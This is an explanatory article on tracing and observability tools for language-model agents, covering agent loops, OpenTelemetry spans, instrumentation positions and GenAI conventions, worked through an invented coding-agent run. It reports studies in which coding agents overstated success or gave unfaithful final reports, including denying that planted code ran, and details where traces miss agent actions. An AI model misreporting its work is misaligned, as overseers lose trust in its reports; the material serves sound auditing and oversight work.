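# Tracing and observability tools for language-model agents

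## What an agent run is and what a trace records of it

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as searching files, running commands and calling web services, adjusting to the results as it goes. A chatbot's user can judge the text it returns, but an agent also edits files, sends messages and changes databases, often with nobody watching. Tracing tools record this work as a trace, a tree of timed entries for model calls, tool calls and their results, which a developer or investigator can open afterwards. Observability platforms such as Langfuse and LangSmith store and display traces, which developers use to debug agents and track cost.

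Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that once an agent has acted, an auditor should be able to reconstruct what it did, check its actions against the rules that applied, and establish who or what was responsible. Whether a trace is good enough for this depends on how software produces it, which in turn depends on how an agent works.

### The agent loop

An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final answer. During a run, the model and the agent framework take turns. The model receives and generates text. The framework is ordinary code that sends messages to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Michael Bolin of OpenAI describes this exchange in Codex, the company's coding agent.

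The framework first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and its arguments, facts about the machine, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for the framework to run a function. A tool call in Codex might name the shell tool and give a command, a working directory and an identifier. The framework, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the request and the output to the prompt, with the same identifier on each, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which the framework treats as the end of the run.

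Other vendors' agents work the same way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes the same steps. GitHub's *The agent loop* adds that each pass through the Copilot agent's loop is exactly one model call, and that the model receives the whole conversation every time. The prompt of the last call therefore holds most of what came before, which helps anyone reconstructing a run. It may not hold everything, because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set limit, the framework replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and later prompts contain only a condensed version of the early steps.

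Every model call and tool call passes through the framework, so it is the obvious place to record a run. But once a tool has started, the framework usually has only the command it sent and the text it got back. This gives a narrow view of a coding agent, whose main output, as Bolin points out, is often the code it changes on the machine. The agent's closing message marks the end of the turn.

### An invented run

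Anthropic illustrates the loop with a request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and briefly reports that all three now pass. In the following invented run, something goes wrong.

A user tells a coding agent to make a failing date test pass without changing the test file. The agent makes three model calls and two shell calls:

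1. The first model call produces a request for a shell command that runs the tests and lists the repository's scripts. The output shows one failing date test and a script whose name suggests that it repairs date handling.
2. The second model call produces a request to run that script, which some earlier developer left in the repository. The script starts another program, its child process, which rewrites both the source file and the test file. The script then runs the tests and prints that all of them pass.
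3. The third model call produces no tool call, only the closing message: "Fixed the date parser; all tests pass."

The model never issued a call to change the test file, and the text returned to it mentioned no change. The run still broke the user's one restriction, although everything the closing message includes may well be accurate.

### Spans, traces, attributes and backends

In OpenTelemetry, a span is a record of one timed operation. OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with accompanying software, for producing and transmitting spans. Maierhöfer (2026) reports in *AI Agent Observability, Tracing & Evaluation with Langfuse* that agent frameworks have converged on it. He writes for a vendor whose product accepts OpenTelemetry data, but his long list of frameworks that ship with it supports the claim.

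According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start time, an end time, and identifiers for itself, its parent and its trace. A trace is all the spans that share a trace identifier. The parent identifiers arrange them into a tree, and the span without a parent is the root. The *Overview* in OpenTelemetry's specification makes the trace identifier 16 random bytes, so programs on different machines can contribute to one trace with practically no risk of a collision. The specification also lets a span link to spans other than its parent, so the structure can be more than a tree.

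Attributes are named values attached to a span, such as the model's name or the number of input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads). Instrumentation is the code that creates a span when an operation happens. An exporter sends finished spans to a backend, which stores and displays traces.

A trace of the invented run could look like this, with times in seconds from the start. OpenTelemetry has its own names for these kinds of spans, but this example uses plain ones.

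| Span | Parent | Time | Typical attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent | none | 0.0–39.2 | agent's name |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 0.1–4.2 | model's name, token counts |
| 3. Shell call | 1 | 4.3–9.0 | tool's name, call identifier |
| 4. Model call | 1 | 9.1–13.5 | model's name, token counts |
| 5. Shell call | 1 | 13.6–35.0 | tool's name, call identifier |
| 6. Model call | 1 | 35.1–39.1 | model's name, token counts |

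The child process ran during the 21 seconds of span 5 but has no span of its own, because nobody instrumented the script. The tree also does not link span 5 to the model call that requested it. Both are children of span 1, so a reader has to infer the link from the order in time, or from a call identifier if the instrumentation kept one. Nian and colleagues regard this as a structural weakness of traces in general, because traces record what each step did but not what it relied on.

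Each span also has a status. The default value, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error. Span 5 would have this status because the script ran to its end, even if the script didn't do what the user wanted. Similarly, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent System Operations* that a software build can terminate normally and leave a program full of bugs.

### Where tracing comes from

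The design is older than language-model agents. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described how Google followed a single web search through what could be thousands of machines. An engineer who saw only that a search was slow could not tell which of many services was at fault. Dapper therefore gave each request an identifier, passed it along with every call from one server to the next, and recorded each call as a span in a tree. The team put the instrumentation into a few libraries that nearly all Google software used, so that application programmers didn't have to add it themselves. Other companies and projects built similar tools, and in 2019 two overlapping open-source efforts, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged to form OpenTelemetry, which Sigelman helped create. On May 21, 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation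 (2026), which hosts OpenTelemetry, announced that the project had graduated, the foundation's top level of maturity, and counted more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies.

Some of Dapper's design choices suit diagnosing slow web pages better than tracing agents. It kept only a fraction of traces, and Sigelman and colleagues found one request in thousands sufficient for many common uses. Sampling like this works for finding a slow service, but not for finding out what one particular run did. Dapper also stored the names of calls but, for privacy, not their contents. The contents matter most in an agent run, because a shell command can do almost anything. The team also reported that they could not say exactly how many of Google's processes supported tracing, since a process that generates no trace data is invisible to the tracer, as the script's child process is.

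### The trace and the agent's own summary

The model generates a run's closing message as it does any other text, from whatever its prompt contains at that point. Instrumentation, by contrast, writes the trace's spans as operations start and finish, regardless of what the model later claims about them.

People mostly read the agent's message, which is often inaccurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and compared each with the session's earlier conversation and tool records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported, so the figure does not measure how often agents made false claims or lied. In a separate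 set of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. These overstatements often accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy.

When agents' final reports are wrong, they seem to err toward claiming completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

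When a report is judged against the session record, a change that never appeared in any tool's output cannot count against it. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, the closing message of the invented run would probably pass as faithful, since the recorded output does show all tests passing. Catching such a case takes evidence from outside the agent, such as the independent file-system logs used in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026). The experiment planted code under the name of a module that the agents' programs would load. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and agents mentioned the security problem in the final report of only 13. Some of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the logs showed that it had.

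A trace is better evidence than a summary, but it is still a report by software about itself, and the OpenTelemetry specification describes it in nearly those words. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates what an integration point reported from what was observed on the machine, and states that neither implies the other. For example, a shell command in a trace does not prove that the corresponding process ran, and a process opening a network connection does not by itself show which agent requested the connection.

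### Four tests of a good account

An account of a run can mostly be judged by four tests: coverage, content, attribution and checkability. These tests follow the framework of Nian and colleagues fairly closely. The framework also includes evidence integrity, the condition that no one could have altered the record without detection, which all four tests assume.

A record passes on coverage if it has an entry for every action that affects something outside the agent, such as editing a file, sending a message, making a payment or writing to a database. The trace of the invented run fails because it has an entry for the shell call but none for the change to the test file, the one effect the user had ruled out. The operating system carried out that write like any other.

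Content concerns whether an entry holds enough to establish what the agent did. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. They measure content as the fraction of required fields that survive for each relevant action, separately from the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record. Span 5 has a tool's name and a duration of 21 seconds, which is very little by this standard. Adding the command and its printed output would identify the script and show a passing test run, but not which files changed. A record can also omit context. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's first draft of an email, and the agent sends a revised draft after a human approves it. A record of the sent email alone would not show whether the run was clean or the agent had worked around a rule.

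Attribution requires a record of which agent and which step caused each effect. Suppose the user of the invented run later notices that the test file changed during span 5. If only one agent was running on an otherwise idle machine, the timing is nearly enough to attribute the change to that span, but not if several agents were working or a colleague was editing the same files. Wong and Chen call matching by timestamp unsafe in such conditions and argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it blames one agent for what another did. Delegation makes attribution harder because, if one agent hands a task to a second, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, a log may show only the second agent's call and omit the first agent and whoever instructed it.

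The last test, checkability, is whether a person can verify a claim from the record in reasonable time. The record must contain the information needed to do so, a requirement that Nian and colleagues formalize. Take a rule π that a machine could check, such as "the agent never writes to the test file". Deciding it requires a set of fields, here the paths of the files that each step wrote. Checking π against a record L shows that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable, written π(L) = ⊥. If even one needed field is missing from every step that could bear on the rule, the result is always ⊥. The proof is trivial, as Nian and colleagues more or less concede, but it implies that recording more spans of the same kind does not help. The invented run's trace could be a hundred times longer and the user still could not learn from it whether the agent obeyed.

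Whether a person can check a trace also depends on how long it takes. Anyone can read six spans in a minute or two, but Maierhöfer puts the traces of long-running agents at hundreds or thousands of entries and mentions teams that report hundreds of thousands. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, settling a single disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the user's reading time.

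## How the recording code sees model calls and tool calls

Every span in the trace of the invented run comes from instrumentation. Other parts of the OpenTelemetry project determine how programs exchange records and what names they use, but only instrumentation observes what happens inside an application (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Later stages cannot restore an operation that the instrumentation missed. Developers can put instrumentation in the agent framework, around single functions, in a gateway between the agent and the model, at the model's provider, or in a coding agent. Its position determines which operations get a span and which fields the span can hold.

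### Tracing inside the framework

Code inside the framework can record model calls and tool calls, along with the agent and conversation they belong to. In the LangChain framework, a developer can register callbacks, functions that LangChain runs whenever a model call or tool call starts, finishes or fails. A callback can open a span when a call starts and close it when the call ends. OpenAI's Agents SDK has built-in tracing instead. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes a fragmented field in which some frameworks include instrumentation and others depend on integrations with observability tools.

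Cloudflare, which hosts web applications and agents, documents several arrangements. The Think framework needs almost no setup. Once a developer enables tracing in the project's configuration, every turn (one request to the agent and its response) produces an agent span, with model calls, tool runs and requests for human approval beneath it. If the agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the task, the sub-agent's spans appear under the operation that started it. Direct calls to the AI SDK, a library from Vercel, need a wrapper, and the developer must supply the agent's name and identifiers with each call because there is no agent object to infer them from.

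If a developer forgets one of these steps, the trace is usually missing and no error appears. Version 7 of the AI SDK moved its OpenTelemetry support into a separate package, and according to Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, the library emits spans only after the application registers that package at start-up. Developers can also record too much. Microsoft's agent framework lets them trace the agent, the client that talks to the model, or both. With both on, the same prompts and responses can appear in two spans, and a hurried reader could mistake one exchange for two.

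Framework tracing covers only what goes through the framework. If a tool's function calls a second model through another library, the trace has one tool span, and the second model's work appears only as part of that span's duration. Developers who write their own agent loop have to create all their spans by hand. Cloudflare cautions that even for the operations its tracing covers, traces are "not a complete or lossless record" of a conversation, partly because spans have a size limit that can cut long messages and tool results short.

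### Wrappers and decorators

A wrapper is a function that takes another function's place, calls it, and does something extra before and after. In pseudocode, a wrapper that records tool calls looks like this:

```
function traced(tool):
    function wrapper(arguments):
        span = start_span(tool.name, parent = current_span())
        try:
            return tool(arguments)
        catch error:
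            span.set_status("Error")
            raise error
        finally:
            span.end()
    return wrapper

run_shell = traced(run_shell)
```

The last line replaces the shell function with the wrapper under the same name, so the framework's calls to `run_shell` now run the wrapper. In the invented run, the second shell call starts at 13.6 seconds. The wrapper opens a span with the tool's name, makes the agent's span its parent, and passes the command to the original function, which runs the repair script. When the script's output comes back, the `finally` block ends the span at 35.0 seconds, and the framework receives the same text it would have received without tracing.

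Suppose instead that the shell function raises an error after ten seconds because the command ran past a time limit. The `catch` block changes the span's status from "Unset" to "Error" and raises the same error again. The `finally` block then ends the span, and the framework handles the error as usual, for instance by telling the model that the command timed out. If the wrapper did not raise the error again, the framework would continue as if the tool had returned nothing, and the tracing code would have changed the run. If the wrapper ended the span only after a successful return, every failed call would be missing from the trace, because exporters send only finished spans.

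Only a raised error reaches the `catch` block. A shell tool may return a failed command's error message as an ordinary result, so that the model can read it and try something else, and the span then has the status "Unset" even though the command failed. The wrapper records nothing if the function never runs, for example because the user refused permission for the command. If the tool starts a background job and returns at once, the span ends while the job is still running. The wrapper has access only to the arguments, the return value, the time and any error, so its span would be the same whether the repair script rewrote the test file or left it alone.

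Instrumentation packages apply the same technique to client libraries, the code that providers publish for calling their models. When the program starts, the package replaces the library's functions with wrappers, so the developer doesn't have to edit each call. The database company Greptime (2026) shows how to turn on OpenTelemetry's package for the OpenAI library with one instruction. Recording the text of prompts and outputs takes a separate setting. Cribl's *Instrument Anthropic Applications with OpenTelemetry* lists what such a package can record for each call to an Anthropic model: the duration, the model requested, the input and output tokens, and settings such as the maximum reply length. According to Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions*, which documents the company's OpenLLMetry packages, a span can also hold the name of the model that answered, which may be a more specific version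 than the one requested.

This method depends on the library not changing after the package's developers write their code for it. OpenLIT's *Monitor Claude using OpenTelemetry* requires version 0.21.0 or later of Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries. Go is a compiled language that gives outside code no easy way to swap functions while a program runs, so the developer has to use a special wrapped client. Providers also keep adding functions to their libraries, and some wrappers pass any function they don't recognize straight to the original client. Calls to a new function then work normally but leave no span.

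A wrapped client records model calls but not tool runs. Tool calls and their output pass through the client only as text, so unless the tool itself is also wrapped, no span records when it started, how long it took or whether it raised an error.

Decorators let a developer choose what to record. A decorator is a marker above a function's definition that wraps the function in code like `traced`. OpenLLMetry labels the resulting spans as workflows, tasks, agents or tools. A developer who wrote a tool can also mark the functions it uses to write files or send messages. But decorators cover only the functions that somebody thought to mark, in code that the developer can edit. In the invented run, an earlier developer's script rewrote the test file. To record that change with a decorator, the agent's developer would have had to know about the script beforehand.

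Handwritten spans have the same limit and take more work. For agents outside its supported frameworks, Cloudflare asks the developer to create the agent, model, tool and approval spans individually. The developer must also put the agent's name and identifiers on the agent and model spans, because the dashboard uses them to connect a span to its agent and conversation.

### Gateways

A gateway is a server that forwards requests from applications to model providers. Companies use gateways to control spending and access, and gateways are also a convenient place to record model calls because every request passes through them. LiteLLM is one example. LiteLLM's *Observability* lists more than a dozen services to which it can send call records, including Langfuse and Helicone, which logs model requests.

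*Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway that Snowflake, a data-platform company, offers as a public preview. The gateway produces a span for each model call that passes through it and for each tool call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools on separate servers. The developer changes only the address to which the application sends its requests. For model calls, the gateway can record the tokens, the sampling settings, and the calling program's version and session. For tool calls, it records the identity behind the call and whether the call completed, failed or broke a policy. It therefore keeps a record of calls that it refused, which a wrapper around the tool's function would miss.

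A gateway also records model calls from programs that nobody has instrumented. Snowflake's examples are notebooks, scheduled jobs and a single request typed at the command line. An auditor can use the gateway's records to find a forgotten script that has been calling a model, which framework tracing would miss.

A gateway can't record tools that run on the agent's own machine. In the invented run, it would record three model calls, with 21.6 seconds between the end of the second and the start of the third. The timing doesn't show whether a command was running or the user was away. If the gateway stores message text, the third request contains the command and its output, but only as the framework passed them on. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* acknowledges this limit. To find out which shell command took 60% of an agent's time, a team needs spans from the coding agent as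 well as the gateway's own. Snowflake's gateway accepts spans from clients only if an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default.

A gateway records a sub-agent's model calls like any others, and can distinguish them from the parent's calls only by whatever label the client sends. In Snowflake's setup for the coding agent OpenCode, for example, the label is a line in OpenCode's configuration file. A script with its own provider key can also bypass the gateway and call the provider directly, leaving no record in the gateway. An organization can narrow this gap by giving provider keys only to the gateway, but that is access control, which no tracing tool can provide.

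### Export by the model provider

On October 14, 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta that lets customers receive OpenTelemetry traces directly from Anthropic. According to its *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the export covers the Messages API, which programs use to send requests to Claude models; Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts; and Anthropic's client libraries (SDKs). Customers receive agent turns, model calls and tool use as spans with durations, token counts and identifiers, and can send them to any backend that accepts OpenTelemetry's standard protocol. Anthropic suggests reviewing an agent's traces and widening its access as it proves reliable. This makes gaps in the traces matter more, because customers would be judging the agent's reliability only on the actions that the traces include.

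Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies that draws on Anthropic's documentation, describes two mechanisms with different coverage. One is API tracing, in which Anthropic's servers produce the spans. An administrator turns it on by adding a destination in the Claude Console, the company's web interface for developers. It covers requests from any program, including one that doesn't use Anthropic's libraries. It also covers tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search, but not tools that run on the customer's side.

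SDK tracing runs inside the customer's program, supports seven programming languages, and covers only code that uses Anthropic's libraries. It records customer-side tools if the library's tool runner executes them, but not tools that Anthropic runs. When both mechanisms are on, their spans for a request appear in one trace. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use only SDK tracing.

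If the coding agent in the invented run used Anthropic's API, API tracing would record three model calls but neither shell call. SDK tracing would add the two shell calls if the developer had used the tool runner. It probably would not add them with a hand-written loop, so the developer would need a wrapper like the one above. The script's child process would be missing in every case. API tracing exports only metadata by default, so the text of the commands would also be missing under that setting.

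According to Anthropic's announcement, the SDKs export traces automatically, but Digital Matters describes SDK tracing as an option that the developer sets in code. Anyone relying on this tracing should make a test call and check that a span arrives. The export is still in beta, so span names and attributes may change, and Digital Matters repeats Anthropic's advice to stay on a fixed version of the library.

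Anthropic keeps a second record of Managed Agents sessions. Because Anthropic runs these agents, the record exists even if the customer hasn't instrumented anything. The Console shows a timeline of each session with its tool calls and their results, and the API provides the raw events. On November 4, Daws (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* that Anthropic had added MLflow, a tool from the data company Databricks, as a destination for the export. The coding agent Claude Code can also send its traces there if configured to.

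### Coding agents and their hooks

Claude Code contains its own instrumentation. The Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, runs Claude Code as a separate process and emits no telemetry itself, so agents built with it produce the same traces. Anthropic describes a span for each turn, which contains spans for the model calls and tool calls. A tool span can contain two more, one for the wait for the user's permission and one for the execution. The invented run would therefore produce up to ten spans instead of six, and a reader could tell whether a delay came from the command or the user. A sub-agent's model calls and tool calls appear under the tool span that started it.

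All of this is off by default. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, a developer has to set one environment variable for telemetry and another for traces, then choose where to send the data. If the destination is unreachable, Claude Code keeps running and drops the data, with no error message unless the developer has asked for one. Claude Code can also send log events, which have a separate switch. One of these events records whether each tool call was allowed or denied, so a refused command can leave a record even though it never ran.

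Claude Code can also trace slightly further into tools than recording code in the other positions can, because it passes the trace's identifier to every shell command it runs. If the command emits its own OpenTelemetry spans, as an up-to-date build system might, they appear under the tool's span. The old repair script in the invented run doesn't emit spans, so the run's trace still has no entry for the child process.

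Developers can also record tool calls with hooks, which are commands that the coding agent runs at set points, such as before and after each tool call. A hook can write a log entry or create a span with the tool's name and arguments. If the hooks run as separate processes, creating a span for the whole call requires the first hook to save the start time and a call identifier where the second can find them. Hooks on tool calls don't record model calls.

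Unlike the other methods, hooks can examine the machine. In the invented run, a hook that listed the changed files after every shell call would have caught the edit to the test file, because it would have read the disk rather than the script's output. It would not have identified which process made the edit, and on a shared machine the edit could have come from someone else. Claude Code can also record each hook run as a span, but only with an additional setting that changes where its logs and traces go.

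### Instrumentation written by agents

To instrument a new framework, a developer needs to find the points where instrumentation can attach, match the framework's operations to OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions (its agreed names and meanings for spans and attributes), test the result, and repair it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 12, 2026) describes a trial in which a team of agents does much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the instrumentation, then check the telemetry it emits using Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for working with the conventions. Engineers review the plan and the finished code.

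Honeycomb, an observability vendor, suggests a simpler approach: asking a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code to add the telemetry. Its sample prompt names a version of the conventions and three fields that every agent span must have. Somebody still has to check whether the code meets these requirements. Weaver automates part of that check and doesn't rely on the coding agent's own claim to have finished, which is useful because such claims often overstate success.

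A check against the conventions can find a span with the wrong name, a missing field, or a token count sent as text instead of a number. Faults like these can make a backend ignore or misread a span. But passing the check means only that the spans match the version of the conventions used in the check. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions for generative AI still had the status "Development" and no official release in August 2026, so code that passed then may need changes later.

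A check of the emitted telemetry cannot detect operations that emitted no span. Suppose a framework has one function for running a single tool and another for running several tools at once, and the instrumentation wraps only the first. In a test with ten tool calls, five of them made at once, the backend receives five tool spans. If all five have the right names and fields, the instrumentation passes, because the telemetry looks the same as it would from a test with only five tool calls. The check also cannot verify that a well-formed value is true. For example, a span that names the wrong parent can satisfy every rule about what a span should contain.

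To find a missing span, a developer needs a separate count of the calls. In a test, the developer can replace the model with fixed replies that call for exactly ten tools, and then count the spans. In real use, the developer can compare records from two positions. If a gateway recorded 40 model calls during a run and the framework's trace has 37, then three calls either bypassed the instrumentation or had their spans lost on the way to the backend. This works for model calls because several positions record them. Fewer positions record local tool calls, and hardly any record what a tool does once it has started. Engineers who review the agents' plan may notice that it leaves out a function, but only if they know the framework well enough to expect it.

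In the table comparing the positions, "as text" means that a tool's call and output appear in the messages, so a recorder that stores message text has a copy of them but no span for the tool itself.

| Position | Model calls | Tool calls | Sub-agents | Effects inside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework tracing or callbacks | Those the framework makes | Those the framework runs | Yes, if the framework starts them | No |
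| Wrapped client library | Those made through the library | As text | Their model calls, if they use the library | No |
| Decorators and hand-written spans | Where a developer adds them | Where a developer adds them | Where a developer adds them | Only in code the developer can edit |
| Gateway | Those sent through it | MCP calls sent through it; local tools as text | Their model calls, if sent through it | No |
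| Anthropic's API tracing | Any client's calls to Anthropic's own platform | Tools that Anthropic runs; others as text | Their model calls | No |
| Anthropic's SDK tracing | Those made through the SDK | Those the tool runner executes | Their model calls, if they use the SDK | No |
| Claude Code's own tracing | Yes | Yes, including waits for permission | Yes, under the tool call that started them | Only if the command emits its own spans |
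| Hooks on tool calls | No | Yes | Depends on where the agent runs hooks | Only what the hook checks for |

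## The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

Two instrumentation packages can record the same model call under different attribute names, producing spans that a backend cannot compare. One might store the input token count as `llm.token_count.prompt` and the other as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. OpenTelemetry's transmission protocol accepts any attribute name, so it delivers both. A chart that queries only one name omits, without raising an error, every call stored under the other.

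OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions that specify, among other things, the names and kinds of spans and the names, types, meanings and valid values of attributes. The attributes for generative AI begin with `gen_ai.` and describe model calls, agents and tools.

### Meanings and requirement levels

A shared attribute name helps only if everyone uses it for the same quantity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` as the number of tokens in the prompt, including any that the provider read from a cache. Some providers report cached tokens separately, so the instrumentation has to add them to the uncached count. For a prompt of 4,200 tokens, 4,000 of them cached, the correct value is 4,200. A package that copied only the uncached count would record 200, even though the attribute's name and type would be correct.

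Each attribute also has a requirement level, which tells the writers of instrumentation when to record it:

- Required attributes must be on every span of that type. For a model call, these are the operation, such as `chat`, and the provider.
- Conditionally required attributes must be present when a stated condition holds. A failed call needs an error type, for example, and the span must name the requested model if the instrumentation has that information.
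- Recommended attributes should be present by default if the instrumentation can easily get them. They include the token counts, the finish reasons (why the model stopped generating) and the name of the model that answered.
- Opt-in attributes appear only if the user turns them on. They include the text of prompts and outputs.

In version 1.40.0 of the conventions, the model-call span had 28 attributes: two required, seven conditionally required, 15 recommended and four opt-in. If the instrumentation had nothing else available, a span with only an operation and a provider would comply, even though it would not identify the model.

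The provider name is a required attribute, but it can be wrong. Many companies offer their models through an interface that works like OpenAI's, and developers call those models with OpenAI's library. Instrumentation on that library may record the provider as `openai` when another company hosts the model. OpenTelemetry describes the provider name as the instrumentation's best guess and suggests that the model names and the server's address may help identify the actual system. The name of the model that answered is therefore better evidence of which model produced an action than the provider name is, but it is only a recommended attribute.

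### Span types

Most span names combine the operation with whatever best identifies its target, so a person can follow the run by skimming a list of spans. Each span also has a kind, such as `CLIENT` for a request to something outside the program, usually over a network, or `INTERNAL` for work inside it.

| Span | Name | Kind | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | operation and requested model, such as `chat example-model` | `CLIENT`, or `INTERNAL` if the model runs in the same process | provider, requested and responding model, token counts, finish reasons, conversation identifier |
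| Agent run | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | `CLIENT` for a remote agent, `INTERNAL` for one in the same process | agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| Workflow | `invoke_workflow` and the workflow's name | `INTERNAL` | workflow's name |
| Tool call | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | `INTERNAL` | tool's name, call identifier |
| Retrieval | `retrieval` and the data source | `CLIENT` | data source's identifier |

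OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives agents on Amazon Bedrock as an example of the `CLIENT` span kind and LangChain agents as an example of `INTERNAL`. The kind suggests how much detail to expect below the agent's span. If an agent runs on another company's servers, the caller's instrumentation can record only the request and response. The agent's model calls and tool calls appear only if that company supplies spans for them.

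A conversation identifier connects runs that belong to the same session. It helps a reader find cases where a user states a restriction in one run and the agent breaks it in a later one. The conventions call for the identifier when the framework or the provider manages the conversation's history. Developers who keep the history in their own code have to add the identifier themselves, so traces from a hand-written agent loop may well lack it.

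A workflow span covers a process with several agents or steps and sits above their spans. A retrieval span records a search of a document collection, usually to find passages for the model's next prompt. MCP calls have their own span types. According to Wang, the conventions also included operations for planning and memory by August 2026.

Two parts of the vocabulary are outside the tree of spans. One is `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, an event that stores a score and explanation from an evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another model. OpenTelemetry only defines how to store the verdict, so the event can hold a false one. For example, an evaluator that read the trace of the invented run might wrongly conclude that the agent had respected the user's restriction, because nothing in the trace suggests otherwise.

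The other part is metrics, which summarize many operations instead of recording each one. The two main client metrics are `gen_ai.client.token.usage`, which counts input and output tokens, and `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, which measures how long calls take. They help track cost and speed but can't show what happened in a single run. They also can't reveal gaps in the instrumentation, because code that fails to record a call usually leaves it out of both the metrics and the trace.

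### The invented run in this vocabulary

Under these conventions, the invented run produces the six spans below. The provider's name is a custom value, which the conventions allow when none of the listed providers applies. The later model calls have the same models, provider and conversation identifier as the first.

```
invoke_agent test-fixer      INTERNAL    0.0–39.2 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = invoke_agent
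│    gen_ai.provider.name = example_ai
│    gen_ai.agent.name = test-fixer
│    gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_71
│
├── chat example-model       CLIENT      0.1–4.2 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = chat
│    gen_ai.provider.name = example_ai
│    gen_ai.request.model = example-model
│    gen_ai.response.model = example-model-0901
│    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 3200
│    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 90
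│    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_call"]
│    gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_71
│
├── execute_tool shell       INTERNAL    4.3–9.0 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
│    gen_ai.tool.name = shell
│    gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_1
│
├── chat example-model       CLIENT      9.1–13.5 s
│    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 3900
│    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 60
│    gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_call"]
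│
├── execute_tool shell       INTERNAL    13.6–35.0 s
│    gen_ai.operation.name = execute_tool
│    gen_ai.tool.name = shell
│    gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_2
│
└── chat example-model       CLIENT      35.1–39.1 s
     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 4200
     gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 11
     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

The tree shows that the model stopped twice to request a tool and once because it had finished, and that the input grew with each call. It does not show what either shell command was.

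Queries can also count tokens twice, because version 1.40.0 recommends token counts on the agent's span as well as on the model calls. If the instrumentation puts the run's total of 11,300 input tokens on the agent's span, a query that adds up all six spans returns 22,600.

The table compares the facts of the run with the fields available for them.

| Fact | Field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
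| The agent was `test-fixer` | `gen_ai.agent.name` | Yes, if available |
| Which model answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Usually |
| The agent used the shell twice | `gen_ai.tool.name`, one span per call | Yes |
| Which model call requested which shell call | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` on the tool's span; the matching identifier is in the model's output message | Only half of the match |
| The user ruled out changes to the test file | Text inside `gen_ai.input.messages` | No, opt-in |
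| The command that started the repair script | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No, opt-in |
| The printed result, "all tests pass" | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No, opt-in |
| The script started a child process | None | No |
| The child process rewrote the test file | None | No |

By default, traces also lack a link between a tool call and the model call that requested it. The tool's span has the call identifier, but the matching identifier is in the model's output message, which is recorded only if the user opts in. Without that message, a reader has to infer the link from the order of the spans, which can fail when two agents share a trace or one model call requests several tools at once.

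Even if a trace included every opt-in attribute, a reader could not tell from it whether the agent followed the user's rule about the test file, because the `gen_ai` attributes have no field for the path of a file that a step wrote.

Developers can add their own attributes, and OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for describing operating-system processes. The process conventions became a release candidate, the step before stable status, in August 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a monthly digest by an observability vendor. They standardize how processes are described, but software still has to record the processes.

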